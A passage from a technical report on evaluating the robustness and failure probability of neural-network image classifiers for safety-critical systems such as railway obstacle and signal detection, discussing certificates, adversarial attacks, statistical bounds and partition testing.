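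The experiment also excluded all pictures that the networks misclassified without an attack, so it does not show whether the monitor catches ordinary errors. The monitor would accept a stable error such as picture C, where sunlight on the green lens made the classifier output "proceed", because all the perturbed copies would get the same wrong label. An attacker who knows about the monitor could also look for a failure point surrounded by other failure points.

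### Scores for a class or a whole distribution

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) combines local estimates into a score for each class. The score is the probability that the network's confidence in the class changes by less than 0.07 when each pixel changes by up to 0.04. The paper estimates this score from 100 pictures per class for a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters, which took less than 21 minutes per class. Aeroplanes scored highest at 99.91%, and cats and ships scored lowest at 99.52%.

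These differences are too small to rank the classes. Levy and colleagues allow an error of five percentage points, over ten times the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Also, all the aeroplane pictures showed one type, the Airbus A320-200, so they were probably more alike than the pictures in other classes.

The stated confidence also depends on the strong assumption that local scores are normally distributed. Levy and colleagues report that the chance of an error above five points is less than 0.16% for every class. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs firm limits on the values it averages, and they rely on the normal assumption to set those limits at five standard deviations on either side. Without that assumption, a local score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and for 100 pictures the inequality guarantees only that the chance of overestimating the class's score by five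 points is at most 61%. A few very weak pictures could lower a class's true score by that much, and a sample of 100 may contain none of them.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, report how many inputs are weak instead of only an average. Their method, ACE, needs a program that generates realistic inputs, and they used one that draws handwritten characters. ACE runs the network on 200 random perturbations of each character and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the rival class's lead. If the lead follows a bell curve, these determine the failure probability. For example, a mean six standard deviations below zero gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹.

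With only 200 samples, nobody can check the shape of the curve that far out. ACE therefore runs multilevel splitting on some of the characters and uses the results to correct the estimates for the rest. With 800 characters, 60 of which went through splitting, the results were:

| Failure probability per perturbation, at most | Share of characters that meet the limit |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% |
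| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% |

This took just under two hours. In about the same time, splitting alone covered 70 characters and plain sampling covered 25. Plain sampling also could not estimate the shares for the two stricter limits. The table also shows that one character in 20 misses even the loosest limit, which an average would hide.

These figures are estimates, despite the word "certifying" in the title, because the correction relies on a relationship that Li, Zhao and colleagues observed but did not prove. They also describe only the characters the program draws. An engineer who wanted the same table for railway signals would need a program that generates signal pictures in realistic proportions, and would have to show that the proportions are realistic.

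### Climbing towards a failure point

An attack searches for a single failure point, usually using the network's weights to guide the search. The gradient of the loss gives its rate of change with respect to each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount, which would be enough if the loss were linear in the pixels.

Real networks are nonlinear, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. If a step takes a pixel outside the ball, the attack moves it back to the nearest allowed value. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it increases the loss. Attackers often repeat it from several random starting points.

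For example, the two-unit network from the discussion of verification outputs "stop" at the input (0.6, 0.4), where the margin over "proceed" is 2x₂ − 0.5 = 0.3. Only x₂ affects this margin, so the attack lowers x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged. With steps of 0.04, the margin falls to 0.22, 0.14, 0.06 and then −0.02. The fourth step reaches the failure point (0.6, 0.24), which lies in the ball of radius 0.16. The failing part of the ball is a strip covering one thirty-second of its area, so random sampling would also find it quickly. In a picture with thousands of pixels, the failing part can be far too small for random sampling to find quickly.

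With a radius of 0.14, the attack stops at x₂ = 0.26 with a margin of 0.02 and finds no failure. The case-by-case proof showed that there is none, but the attack alone cannot establish that. It visits only a few points, and it can get stuck where every small step lowers the loss even though a failure point lies further away.

The gradient can also be useless. Suppose a developer rounds each pixel to one of ten brightness levels before it reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack never changes the input. The classifier may still change its answer when a pixel crosses from one level to the next. The attack would miss this, so a developer who relied on it would report high robustness even if small changes to the input often changed the answer.

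A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, and the distance to that example is an upper limit on the robustness radius. Webb and colleagues mention an earlier method that estimated a lower limit for the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but its estimates were often larger than the distance to an example that attackers had already found.

### Searching among natural changes

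Attacks on individual pixels reveal little about how a network handles rain or a tilted camera, so other researchers search for failures among changes that a camera might encounter. Zhong and colleagues defined neighbour accuracy as the share of a picture's rotated and shifted variants that a network labels correctly, and used it to measure how common weak inputs are. Their CIFAR-10 networks labelled about 90% of the original test pictures correctly, but 42% of the test pictures had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75.

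Calculating neighbour accuracy requires the correct label, which a system in service doesn't have. Zhong and colleagues therefore also measured how much the variants' labels differ, because they noticed that a weak picture's variants tend to receive several different labels. They square the share of variants that receive each label and add the results. If the network labels two of five variants "bird", two "aeroplane" and one "cat", the sum is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. If all five receive the same label, the sum is 1.

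With 15 variants per picture, this detector had an average F1 score of 96.5% at the 0.75 cut-off. A detector gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the weak pictures and raises few false alarms. The average fell to 72.9% at a cut-off of 0.5, which is a stricter definition of weakness. The good result at 0.75 is not very surprising, because the detector uses the same kind of random variants that define a weak picture. Like DEM, it cannot detect a problem when all of a picture's variants receive the same wrong label, because the picture then gets a perfect score.

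A second detector uses one of the network's internal layers and needs no variants once it has been trained. Its average F1 score was lower, at 76.9% for the 0.75 cut-off. Zhong and colleagues also tried it on networks that steer a car in a simulator, with rain and fog added to the pictures. About 46% of the pictures that a network handled correctly were weak, and the detector's best F1 score was 78.9%.

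Flagging pictures with low confidence was a poor substitute for either detector. In one set of clothing pictures, about 7,150 of the 10,000 test pictures were weak, but a confidence threshold found only 392 of them. Nearly all the pictures it flagged were weak, but the network's confidence was high for most of the other weak pictures.

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader test of two traffic-sign classifiers, in which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security took part. The classifiers labelled 99.0% and 97.4% of the test pictures correctly. For each type of change, the robustness score is the share of correctly labelled pictures for which the testers found no change within the allowed range that produced a wrong label. Both classifiers scored at least 93.9% for rotation, Gaussian noise and uniform changes in brightness, perhaps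 partly because their training had included small rotations and brightness changes.

More realistic changes lowered scores more. Scores fell sharply when some parts of a sign could get brighter while others got darker, as happens with shadows and reflections, and they were very low for stickers. Combining changes also lowered one score, from 94.7% for shifting the picture and 93.0% for rescaling it to 85.5% for both. If the two kinds of failure were independent and did not interact, about 88% of the pictures would have withstood both. Testing each change separately can therefore overstate how well a classifier works on real roads.

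Otte, Yang and Oswan of Siemens, in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024), searched directly for harmful combinations. Their network marks the pixels that belong to the railway track in pictures taken from the front of a train. They measured its accuracy by dividing the area where the marked track and the true track overlap by the total area the two cover together. This ratio is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 if the two don't overlap.

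Otte and colleagues used a search to choose six of 12 changes to the pictures, including rain, fog, blur and noise, and to set their order and strength. They limited the strength of each change so that, on its own, it would lower the average accuracy over all pictures by only about 1%. Many of the changes have no usable gradient, so they used an evolutionary search, which varies and recombines earlier settings and keeps those that lower accuracy most.

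They sorted 8,500 pictures into 30 groups of similar scenes and ran a separate search for each group. The most damaging chain lowered the ratio by 0.65 for pictures taken at night or in tunnels, 0.44 for snowy scenes with a windscreen wiper, and only 0.08 for yellow fields. Blur appeared in every chain, usually near the start, and fog in only three. Searching a group of 300 pictures took about 20 hours, so at that rate the whole collection would take about 25 days on one graphics processor.

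Part of the performance loss at night probably comes from how the limits were set, because a change that lowers performance by 1% on average over all pictures may lower it much more on dark ones. Otte and colleagues switched off brightness changes for some groups for this reason. An engineer should also check that a person can still see the track after all six changes, because several mild changes together might hide it. The results are most useful as a list of conditions to investigate, and they don't show how often a train will meet those conditions.

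### When the measures disagree

A ball can contain an adversarial example even when random noise almost never causes a failure there. The weighted-sum classifier described earlier can be fooled by a chosen change of just over 0.005 per pixel. But if each pixel changes by a random amount of up to 0.03, equally likely to be up or down, the chance of a label change is below 10⁻⁶⁰ by Hoeffding's inequality.

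Trained networks show the same pattern. In their evaluation of DeepPAC, Li and colleagues also ran PROVERO, which tests for PAC robustness by random sampling. They allowed 1% of the inputs in a region to fail and required 99.9% confidence. For most of the handwritten digits, PROVERO accepted changes of more than 100 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel, although PGD had found failures at smaller distances. Most of DeepPAC's radii lay between the largest radius that a verifier could prove robust and the smallest at which PGD found a failure.

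PROVERO only tests whether at most 1% of random perturbations fail, so a single failure point doesn't contradict its result. Li and colleagues conclude that its radii are too large, which is true of them as estimates of the robustness radius. Random and chosen perturbations also gave different results in the traffic-sign study. The classifier with 99.0% accuracy did well under Gaussian noise, but the testers could change its answer for virtually every picture by choosing a small change for each pixel.

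Zhao associates worst-case measures with security and probabilistic ones with safety, which is a sensible starting point. An attacker who can alter the picture will look for a perturbation that works, however rare among random ones. An engineer defending against such an attacker needs a proof, or at least the results of strong attacks. Webb and colleagues warn that their method may miss the failures that matter if there is an effective adversary.

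For accidental hazards, the probability of failure is more relevant, but only if the perturbations resemble those the system meets in use. Independent noise in every pixel poorly models low sun or a wet lens, which change many pixels together. A search like the one at Siemens can identify dangerous conditions, and the engineer can then estimate from recordings how often they occur.

The engineer also has to consider how long a perturbation lasts. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, but a scratch on the lens stays in the same place. If one camera in 10,000 has a scratch that makes the classifier miss red signals, the average failure rate may look small even though the train carrying that camera misses signals repeatedly. Comparing several frames before acting helps against random noise but would not protect that train.

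## Can one tested input stand for its neighbours? The argument premise by premise

An engineer who has tested a few hundred pictures, and has a certificate for each, might defend the small test set with four premises:

1. The classifier gives the same label throughout a ball around each tested picture.
2. The right label is also the same throughout that ball.
3. The classifier labelled the tested picture correctly.
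4. Together, the balls contain nearly all the pictures that the system will meet in use, weighted by how often they occur.

The first three premises imply that the classifier is right everywhere inside the balls. If a picture x′ is in the ball around a tested picture x, the classifier gives x′ the same label as x (premise 1). That label is right for x (premise 3), and any label that is right for x is also right for x′ (premise 2). Errors can therefore occur only outside the balls, so the failure probability p is at most u, the probability that the next picture from the operational profile falls outside all of them. Showing in this way that p is at most 0.0001 requires balls that together contain at least 99.99% of the profile.

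If premises 1 and 2 have exceptions, the bound becomes

p ≤ u + a + b

Here a is the probability that the next picture lies in a ball but the classifier gives it a different label from the tested picture, and b is the probability that it lies in a ball but has a different correct label from the tested picture. A sampling-based certificate that allows failures in 1% of each ball can't support a target of 0.0001, because a alone could be 0.01.

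Premises 1 to 3 can hold perfectly for a very bad classifier. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) shows how to build a network that gives each input the label of the labelled picture nearest to it in L∞ distance. By the separation argument given earlier, this network is correct and certifiably robust at every labelled picture, with a radius of about 0.105 for the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10.

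Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, applied the same nearest-picture rule to new CIFAR-10 pictures, and it mislabelled 82% of them. (They label this column "accuracy" in their table, but they treat the figures as error rates in the text, and comparing raw pixels could hardly be 82% accurate.) So a classifier can label 50,000 pictures correctly, with a certificate for each, and still mislabel 82% of new ones. Any conclusion about inputs outside the balls depends on premise 4.

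### Small changes that alter the right label

Premise 2 is about the world, so no analysis of the network can establish it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter the right label but not the classifier's answer. For each of 100 handwritten digits, their program found the closest picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within a set limit per pixel. They also made some changes by hand. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a new label.

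With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the program succeeded for 37% of the digits and the handmade changes for 88%. One network had a certificate at this radius for 87% of the ordinary test digits, but its labels matched people's on only 60% of the digits altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates were valid, but the network kept the old label for pictures that now showed something else.

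A change of 0.4 is very large, as certificates for photographs usually cover changes of about 0.03. Premise 2 is much more likely to hold at that size, but it can still fail. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer matched their labels. However, an attack had selected those pictures, and a random picture from the same ball is much less likely to mismatch its label.

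Ordinary scenes can also violate premise 2. Suppose a person in dark clothes stands on the track at night, and their pixels differ from the background by only 0.02. The L∞ ball of radius 0.03 around a picture of the empty track then contains the same scene with the person in it. If the classifier correctly labels the empty track "clear" and has a certificate for that ball, the certificate proves that the classifier will also label the scene with the person "clear".

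An engineer could try to choose a safe radius from data by measuring the smallest distance between pictures with different labels. That estimate is fragile, because a single picture that appears twice with different labels reduces it to zero, as happened in SVHN before Yang and colleagues cleaned the data. The measurements also vary. For CIFAR-100, Park and colleagues measured 0.067 between training pictures but 0.114 between test and training pictures. For Restricted ImageNet, Park and colleagues report 0.235, while Yang and colleagues had measured 0.180.

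The measured distance is also a poor guide to the radius that suits a classifier. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that training with a radius of about twice the reference value derived from class separation gave the best overall accuracy on two-dimensional data. On CIFAR-10, the best radius was less than a fifth of the reference value.

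To show statistically that b is at most 0.0001, an engineer would need about 30,000 labelled draws without a violation, but the argument was meant to avoid that labelling. The evidence for premise 2 therefore has to come from knowledge of how the scene and the sensor produce the picture. For example, an engineer might show from the lamp's brightness and the camera's exposure that any picture of a lit signal differs by at least 0.2 in some pixel from any picture of an unlit one. Braband and Schäbe similarly expect safety proofs in general to be easier for sensor data whose structure follows from physics.

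Another help would be a distance measure under which a picture is always closer to pictures with the same correct label than to any others. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone who had it could correctly label any new picture by comparing it with one labelled example from each class and choosing the label of the closest.

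### Counting the balls

MNIST digits have 28 by 28 pixels, so each picture is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of 0.2, and five such cubes fit along each dimension. Covering the whole space takes

5^784 ≈ 10^548

cubes. No cleverer arrangement needs fewer, because each cube has a volume of 0.2^784 and the whole space has a volume of 1. With 30,000 tests, an engineer covers practically none of it.

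Premise 4 is about probability, not volume, so this count weakens the argument less than it seems to. Nearly all of those cubes contain only meaningless patterns that no camera will record. If the pictures in use varied in six independent ways, each needing five steps, 5^6 = 15,625 balls would cover them. With ten ways, it would take 9.8 million.

But five steps may be far too few for some kinds of variation. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel takes a picture out of any small L∞ ball, so this kind of movement alone needs a separate ball for each position. Engineers have to measure whether real pictures are concentrated enough for premise 4.

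### How far a new picture is from the nearest tested one

Suppose an engineer treats 5,000 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits as tested and the other 5,000 as new. No two of these digits are closer than 0.33 in L∞, so no new digit falls within 0.1 of a tested one. If the digits are independent draws from the profile, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the balls of radius 0.1 around the 5,000 tested digits contain at most 0.06% of the profile.

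Coverage is no better for colour photographs. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) reports that the two closest CIFAR-10 training pictures are 701 apart in L2 when brightness runs from 0 to 255, which is about 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average pair is 19 apart on that scale. An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 reaches at most 1.7 from its centre in L2, so no training picture lies in another's ball. The same split into halves shows that 25,000 balls contain at most about 0.012% of the profile, whereas premise 4 needs 99.99%.

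Larger balls can violate premise 2. For 82% of new CIFAR-10 pictures, the closest training picture in L∞ has a different label. If all the balls have the same radius and the engineer increases it, the first ball to reach such a picture is centred on a training picture with a different label, so premises 1 to 3 can't all hold for that ball. Equal L∞ balls around the training pictures can therefore correctly cover at most 18% of new pictures, whatever their radius. For MNIST, the closest training picture has a different label 21% of the time, so the limit is 79%. Adjusting each radius separately or using another norm might raise these limits.

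Testing more pictures also helps only slowly. If pictures vary in d independent ways, halving the typical distance to the nearest tested picture takes about 2^d times as many tested pictures, or about a million times as many when d = 20.

Yousefzadeh also checked whether test pictures at least lie between the training pictures, meaning inside their convex hull. The convex hull of a set of pictures contains every blend of them in proportions that add up to 100%. Every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test picture lay outside the convex hull of its training set. Yousefzadeh cautions that pixel distances are not always meaningful, since changing only the background behind a cat can produce a picture far from the original.

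An engineer could instead measure distance in a network's internal layers, where pictures of the same kind of object tend to be close together. But the CIFAR-10 test pictures were also outside the hull in a 64-dimensional internal layer. Premise 2 is also harder to defend when distance is measured in internal layers. If the network fails to detect a person on the track, its internal values are nearly the same with and without the person, so two pictures with different correct labels are close together.

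A classifier that is stable at the tested pictures may not be stable elsewhere. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, studied networks trained to withstand perturbations. They measured how far each test picture was from its nearest training pictures in a network's internal layers. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more often as this distance grew, and about half of the test pictures were in "blind spots" where a small perturbation easily changed the label.

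On MNIST, where the trained networks withstood attacks well, slightly changing the contrast or adding a grey background created blind spots. The networks still labelled these digits almost as accurately as before, but small perturbations easily changed the labels. Networks whose training had included a proof of robustness had the same weakness. More recent networks are more robust on CIFAR-10, so the share of blind spots is probably smaller today. However, a certificate for one picture is still weak evidence about a picture far from it.

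### Neighbouring video frames

Video is a more favourable case, because the next frame does occur in use and often looks almost the same as the last one. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames on either side of it, all within about 0.3 seconds. Four trained reviewers compared each neighbour with the original frame and discarded it if the object had moved significantly, the blur or background had changed significantly, or the label was wrong.

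They then counted a video as correct only if the classifier labelled all the remaining neighbours correctly. In one of the two collections, the accuracy of the best network fell from 84.8% on the original frames to 70.2% by this stricter count. At least 17% of the frames it labelled correctly therefore had a nearly identical neighbour it got wrong. In the other collection, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 84.7%.

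Training against L∞ perturbations helped only a little. In the first collection, the accuracy of a network trained this way fell from 54.3% to 40.8%, a drop about three percentage points smaller than for other networks of similar accuracy. Training with added noise or blur did not help substantially. Certificates for small L∞ balls may therefore not cover the differences between neighbouring frames that cause errors.

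The stricter count overstates the problem for an average frame, since a video fails if even one of its roughly 20 frames is bad. In an earlier measurement cited by Shankar and colleagues, Keren Gu and colleagues compared single frames up to 0.3 seconds apart and found a loss of only about 3%. The networks are also several years old. Still, a 3% loss is 300 times the target of 0.0001, so one correct frame could not have stood for its neighbours in these systems.

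### What unlabelled pictures can save

Engineers can check premise 4 without new labels. They fix the tested pictures and the radii, then draw n new pictures independently from the operational profile and see whether each lies in a ball. If all n do, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that u is at most about 3/n. Since the classifier is right inside the balls, p is also at most about 3/n.

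For a target of 0.0001, this takes 30,000 new pictures, the same number as ordinary testing. They don't need labels, but someone still has to record them on separate occasions. They must not include the pictures at the centres of the balls, because each of those lies in its own ball however little of the profile the balls cover.

The method still works if some pictures fall outside the balls. A person labels those pictures, and the engineer checks the classifier's answers against the labels. If 90% of the 30,000 pictures lie in balls and the classifier is right on the other 3,000, it is right on all 30,000, and p is at most 0.0001 with 95% confidence. At one minute per label, this saves 450 hours of work, minus the time spent labelling the tested pictures at the centres of the balls.

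The saving does not depend on the certificates. The engineer can run the network on each new picture to get its answer, and then needs only the right label, which by premise 2 is the same as the tested picture's. An uncertified network that answers all 30,000 correctly gets the same bound. The certificates are useful for pictures that nobody has sampled. If the mix of pictures changes after the system enters service but the new pictures stay inside the balls, the certified network is still right, while the bound for an uncertified one no longer applies.

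For collections like CIFAR-10, the saving is close to zero, because almost no new picture lies in a ball. It could be large for a fixed camera pointed at one level crossing under steady light. If the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of one brightness step, two 10,000-pixel pictures of the unchanged scene will almost always be within 0.03 of each other in L∞. People would then label mainly the pictures in which something has changed. The picture of the person in dark clothes would still be a problem, because it would inherit the label "clear".

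### Why perturbed copies are not new draws

Correct answers on 30,000 slightly perturbed pictures, made by copying each of 100 labelled pictures 300 times, are weaker evidence than correct answers on 30,000 independent pictures. Suppose the classifier fails on every picture taken in fog, and fog makes up 1% of the profile. The chance that none of the 100 original pictures shows fog is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The copies do not change that chance, because a slightly altered picture of a clear day still shows a clear day. With 30,000 independent pictures, the chance of missing the fog would be about 10^−131.

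Survey statisticians have a formula for samples that consist of groups of similar items. If there are g groups of m items, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two items in the same group, the sample is worth about

g·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent items when estimating an average. With 100 groups of 300 copies and ρ = 0.9, that is 111. With ρ = 1, where all copies of a picture are right or wrong together, it is exactly 100. Greater local robustness brings ρ closer to 1, so the more stable the classifier is, the less its answers on the copies add. If a certificate already covers them, they add nothing, because the engineer knew the results in advance.

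Braband and Schäbe suggest a more promising way to enlarge a sample. If each case is a long sequence of sensor readings describing an object, an engineer can sometimes combine parts of different sequences to describe a new object. They also mention fitting a model to the data and drawing new cases from it. Both methods can produce cases that differ substantially from the originals, but the bound on p then depends on whether these cases occur in realistic proportions.

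### Equivalence classes and their critics

In partition testing, software testers run only one or a few tests from each equivalence class. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program is right on all its inputs or wrong on all of them. If every class is homogeneous, one successful test per class proves that the program is correct.

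They argue that engineers can't use this in practice. Knowing that a class is homogeneous requires an analysis of the program so thorough that it amounts to a correctness proof. If the classes are not homogeneous, an input that passes its test may share its class with inputs on which the program fails, and the division has not made testing any easier. After a failure in service, engineers can always say that a finer division would have separated the good inputs from the bad ones, but they did not know where to divide before the failure.

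Hamlet and Taylor also compared the confidence that the two kinds of testing provide. A program has to pass about 4.6 million tests drawn from the operational profile to show with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses. One successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. In their simulations, partition testing was clearly better at finding failures only when some classes contained a high concentration of them.

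Local robustness certificates partly answer this criticism. If premise 2 holds, a certified ball is a homogeneous class, and the verifier supplies the proof that Hamlet and Taylor thought engineers would generally lack. But their result requires the classes to cover every input, and the balls leave many out. The remaining inputs form a class with an unknown mixture of right and wrong answers, and for photographs this class contains nearly the whole profile.

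In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) treat the equivalence of inputs in a class as only a belief, which a test can contradict. An engineer first defines categories, such as time of day (day or night) and traffic (vehicle ahead or not). Each input has one value in every category, and inputs with the same combination of values form a class. Believed equivalence holds for a system as long as all tests within each class have the same result, for example "vehicle detected correctly".

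Suppose the system then misses a white lorry in snow, although it has passed other tests in the same class. If the system is at fault, the engineers correct it. If they accept the behaviour as a limitation, they refine the classes, either by splitting a category value in two (white vehicles and others) or by adding a category (snow or no snow). When the inputs are numbers, the engineers can also require the result to stay the same within a ball around the new case, so that the new class contains more than a single point.

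The number of tests depends on how many combinations the engineers want to cover. With m categories of at least S values each, one test per combination takes at least S^m tests. For 50 categories with two values, that is 2^50, or about 10^15. Engineers often settle for covering every combination of values in any γ of the categories. If no category has more than S values, this takes at most

C(m, γ) · S^γ

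tests, where C(m, γ) is the number of ways to choose γ categories out of m. For pairs of categories (γ = 2), this gives at most 1,225 × 4 = 4,900 tests. A refinement can leave new combinations untested, and Cheng and Yan bound the additional tests by C(m, γ − 1) · S^γ, or 200 in this example. None of these numbers limits the failure probability, because a single success says little about the rest of a class that is only believed to be uniform.

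Cheng and Yan tried the method on a small network that keeps a car in its lane. The network has six inputs, including the car's sideways speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, and they sorted its steering output into five classes. Whenever two tests in the same input class led to different steering classes, their program split the range of one input. The six ranges had 63 intervals in total after 1,000 tests, 106 after 40,000 and 115 after 80,000.

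The slowdown suggests that the classes were becoming stable, but the last 40,000 tests still produced nine new cuts, about one per 4,400 tests. By the end, the intervals formed 41 × 22 × 18 × 15 × 16 × 3, or about 11.7 million, combinations, and the 80,000 tests could have reached fewer than 1% of them. Many of the others may never occur on a road, but this has to be shown from the operational profile.

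### Certified on all the data, unstable on the next input

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* that the next picture may still be unstable even if every picture in the training and test sets has a certificate. Their theorem concerns networks that sort inputs with n values into two classes, where inputs from different classes are always at least a fixed distance apart.

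For some distributions, they construct a network that labels all the training and test data correctly and is stable around every one of those inputs. They then show that, for infinitely many other distributions, the same network is stable around all M training and test inputs with probability (1 − q)^M. But with probability q, the next input is one whose label an arbitrarily small perturbation can change. Here q = k/2^(n+1), and k depends on the distribution.

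Bastounis and colleagues conclude that engineers would need to certify data sets whose size grows exponentially with n to minimise the risk. This is right if the aim is to rule out even the rarest instability. For n = 784 and k = 1, q is about 10^−236, so no realistic data set would reveal the instability, but a failure probability that small would not matter for safety.

For a target such as 0.0001, the number of dimensions n makes no difference. The expression (1 − q)^M is the same one that leads to the rule of three. If an engineer draws 30,000 inputs independently from the operational profile and certifies them all, then with 95% confidence at most 0.01% of future inputs are unstable at that radius. The theorem refutes the inference from "certified on all our data" to "stable on all future inputs", but not this statistical bound. The bound needs no labels, but it covers only stability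 and does not limit the number of wrong answers.

The theorem also shows that accuracy alone does not guarantee stability. For some distributions, a network can label all its training and test data correctly yet be unstable on nearly half of those points, even though a stable network with almost identical weights exists. The proof places data exactly on the unstable network's decision boundary, so it does not establish how often ordinary training produces such a network.

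### When a grid of tests is enough

The argument is strongest for systems with only a few inputs, because engineers can cover the whole input space and do not need to know the operational profile. Suppose a controller has six inputs, each scaled between 0 and 1. Testing every combination of the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 takes 5^6 = 15,625 tests. Every possible input lies within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of a tested point.

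Testing the grid points finds every error that occupies a large enough region, and a limit on how steeply the scores change can guarantee that an error with a wide enough margin does so. Suppose no score changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. Between an input and the nearest grid point, at most 0.1 away, a wrong label's score can fall by at most 0.2 and the right label's score can rise by at most 0.2. If the wrong label leads by more than 0.4 at the input, it still leads at the grid point, and the test there fails, provided the right label is the same at both points. If all 15,625 tests pass, no such error exists anywhere.

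This result is stronger than a bound of 3/n because it holds with certainty and for any mix of inputs. It also takes about half of the 30,000 tests that the bound requires for a target of 0.0001. However, the grid can miss two kinds of error. The first is an error with a lead of 0.4 or less, which the engineer can prevent by making the system abstain whenever the lead is that small. The second is an error close to where the correct label changes, for example from "brake" to "continue". There the engineer needs a finer grid, or a rule that either action is acceptable within a narrow strip.

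An engineer can use a verifier instead of the limit on steepness. The engineer divides the input space into 15,625 cells with sides of 0.2, uses the verifier to prove that the label is constant within each cell, and runs one test per cell. Cells in which the label changes have to be split further.

The number of tests rises quickly with precision and with the number of inputs. Halving the grid spacing for six inputs increases it from 15,625 to a million, which is feasible if a simulator can supply the right answers. For ten inputs, the finer grid needs 10 billion tests. Because a network that recognises obstacles in camera images has thousands of inputs, a grid is practical only for the decision that follows recognition, such as whether to brake given an obstacle's distance and the train's speed.

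## From local stability to a failure probability in use

A grid with a proof for every cell can rule out errors, but most safety targets tolerate a few. An engineer can then estimate how often the classifier errs in each cell, and weight that rate by how often inputs from the cell occur in use. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed this model in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). If the classifier errs on a share λᵢ of the inputs in cell i, and the cell contains a share wᵢ of the operational profile, the failure probability per input is

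p = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

Suppose three cells hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the profile, and the classifier errs on 0%, 1% and 20% of the inputs in them. Then p = 0 + 0.003 + 0.02 = 0.023. The plain average of the three rates is 0.07, because it gives the rare cell the same weight as the others. If the profile changes to 40%, 30% and 30%, p rises to 0.063, which the engineer can calculate without running new tests.

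The formula is exact because the cells, unlike the balls around tested pictures, cover the whole input space. But the engineer needs a weight and an error rate for every cell, including cells with no recorded inputs.

### A test case with two inputs

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the model on a problem from the AI Dependability Assessment challenge, which Siemens set for student teams in 2021. An assessor chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution over the square, draws points from the distribution, and labels those inside the region red and the rest green. A safety expert trains a classifier on these points and must give an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next point drawn. Labelling a red point green is the dangerous error, as with a traffic light.

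The expert must also justify every assumption and outline how the method would extend to more inputs. Siemens suggested that a bound of 10⁻³ or lower could be enough for some safety-related uses, while safety-critical uses need much lower values. The task was this simple because anyone who cannot bound the error with two inputs is unlikely to do so with camera images.

The model takes four steps:

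1. Divide the square into cells. Zhao and colleagues estimated r, the separation between red and green, as 0.004013 from the recorded points. They chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, none of which contains recorded points of both colours.
2. Estimate each cell's weight. They placed a bell curve over every recorded point and averaged the curves to get a smooth density. A cell's weight is the density at its centre times its area, 0.000016. This step needs no labels.
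3. Estimate each cell's error rate. They drew random points in the cell and counted how many the classifier labelled differently from the cell's correct label.
4. Multiply each weight by its error rate and add the results.

The bell curves had a standard deviation of 0.2, fifty times the side length of a cell. Neighbouring cells therefore get almost the same weight, and the smoothing would hide a narrow concentration of inputs.

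Step 3 requires a correct label for every cell. If a cell contains a labelled point, that point's label applies to the whole cell. If later data show both colours in one cell, the model sets that cell's error rate to 1. If a cell is empty, the classifier labels random points in it and the majority label counts as correct.

Both the weights and the error rates are estimates, so the result needs a measure of uncertainty. Writing E for the estimate of a quantity and V for the variance of that estimate, Zhao and colleagues use

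E[p] = Σ E[wᵢ] · E[λᵢ]

V[p] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² · V[wᵢ] + E[wᵢ]² · V[λᵢ] + V[wᵢ] · V[λᵢ] )

In the three-cell example, suppose only the third cell is uncertain. Its weight is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and its error rate is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The three terms are 0.000016, 0.000016 and 0.0000006, and the square root of their sum is 0.0057. If the estimate follows a bell curve, p is at most 0.023 + 1.96 × 0.0057 = 0.034 with 97.5% confidence.

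### The six assumptions

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends the model and discusses how each assumption could fail.

| Assumption | Main doubt |
|---|---|
| The correct label is stable within some distance r, and the data suffice to estimate r | New data can reveal a smaller separation, so the estimate needs updating in service |
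| The recorded data follow the operational profile | Developers often collect similar numbers of each class, whatever their frequency in use |
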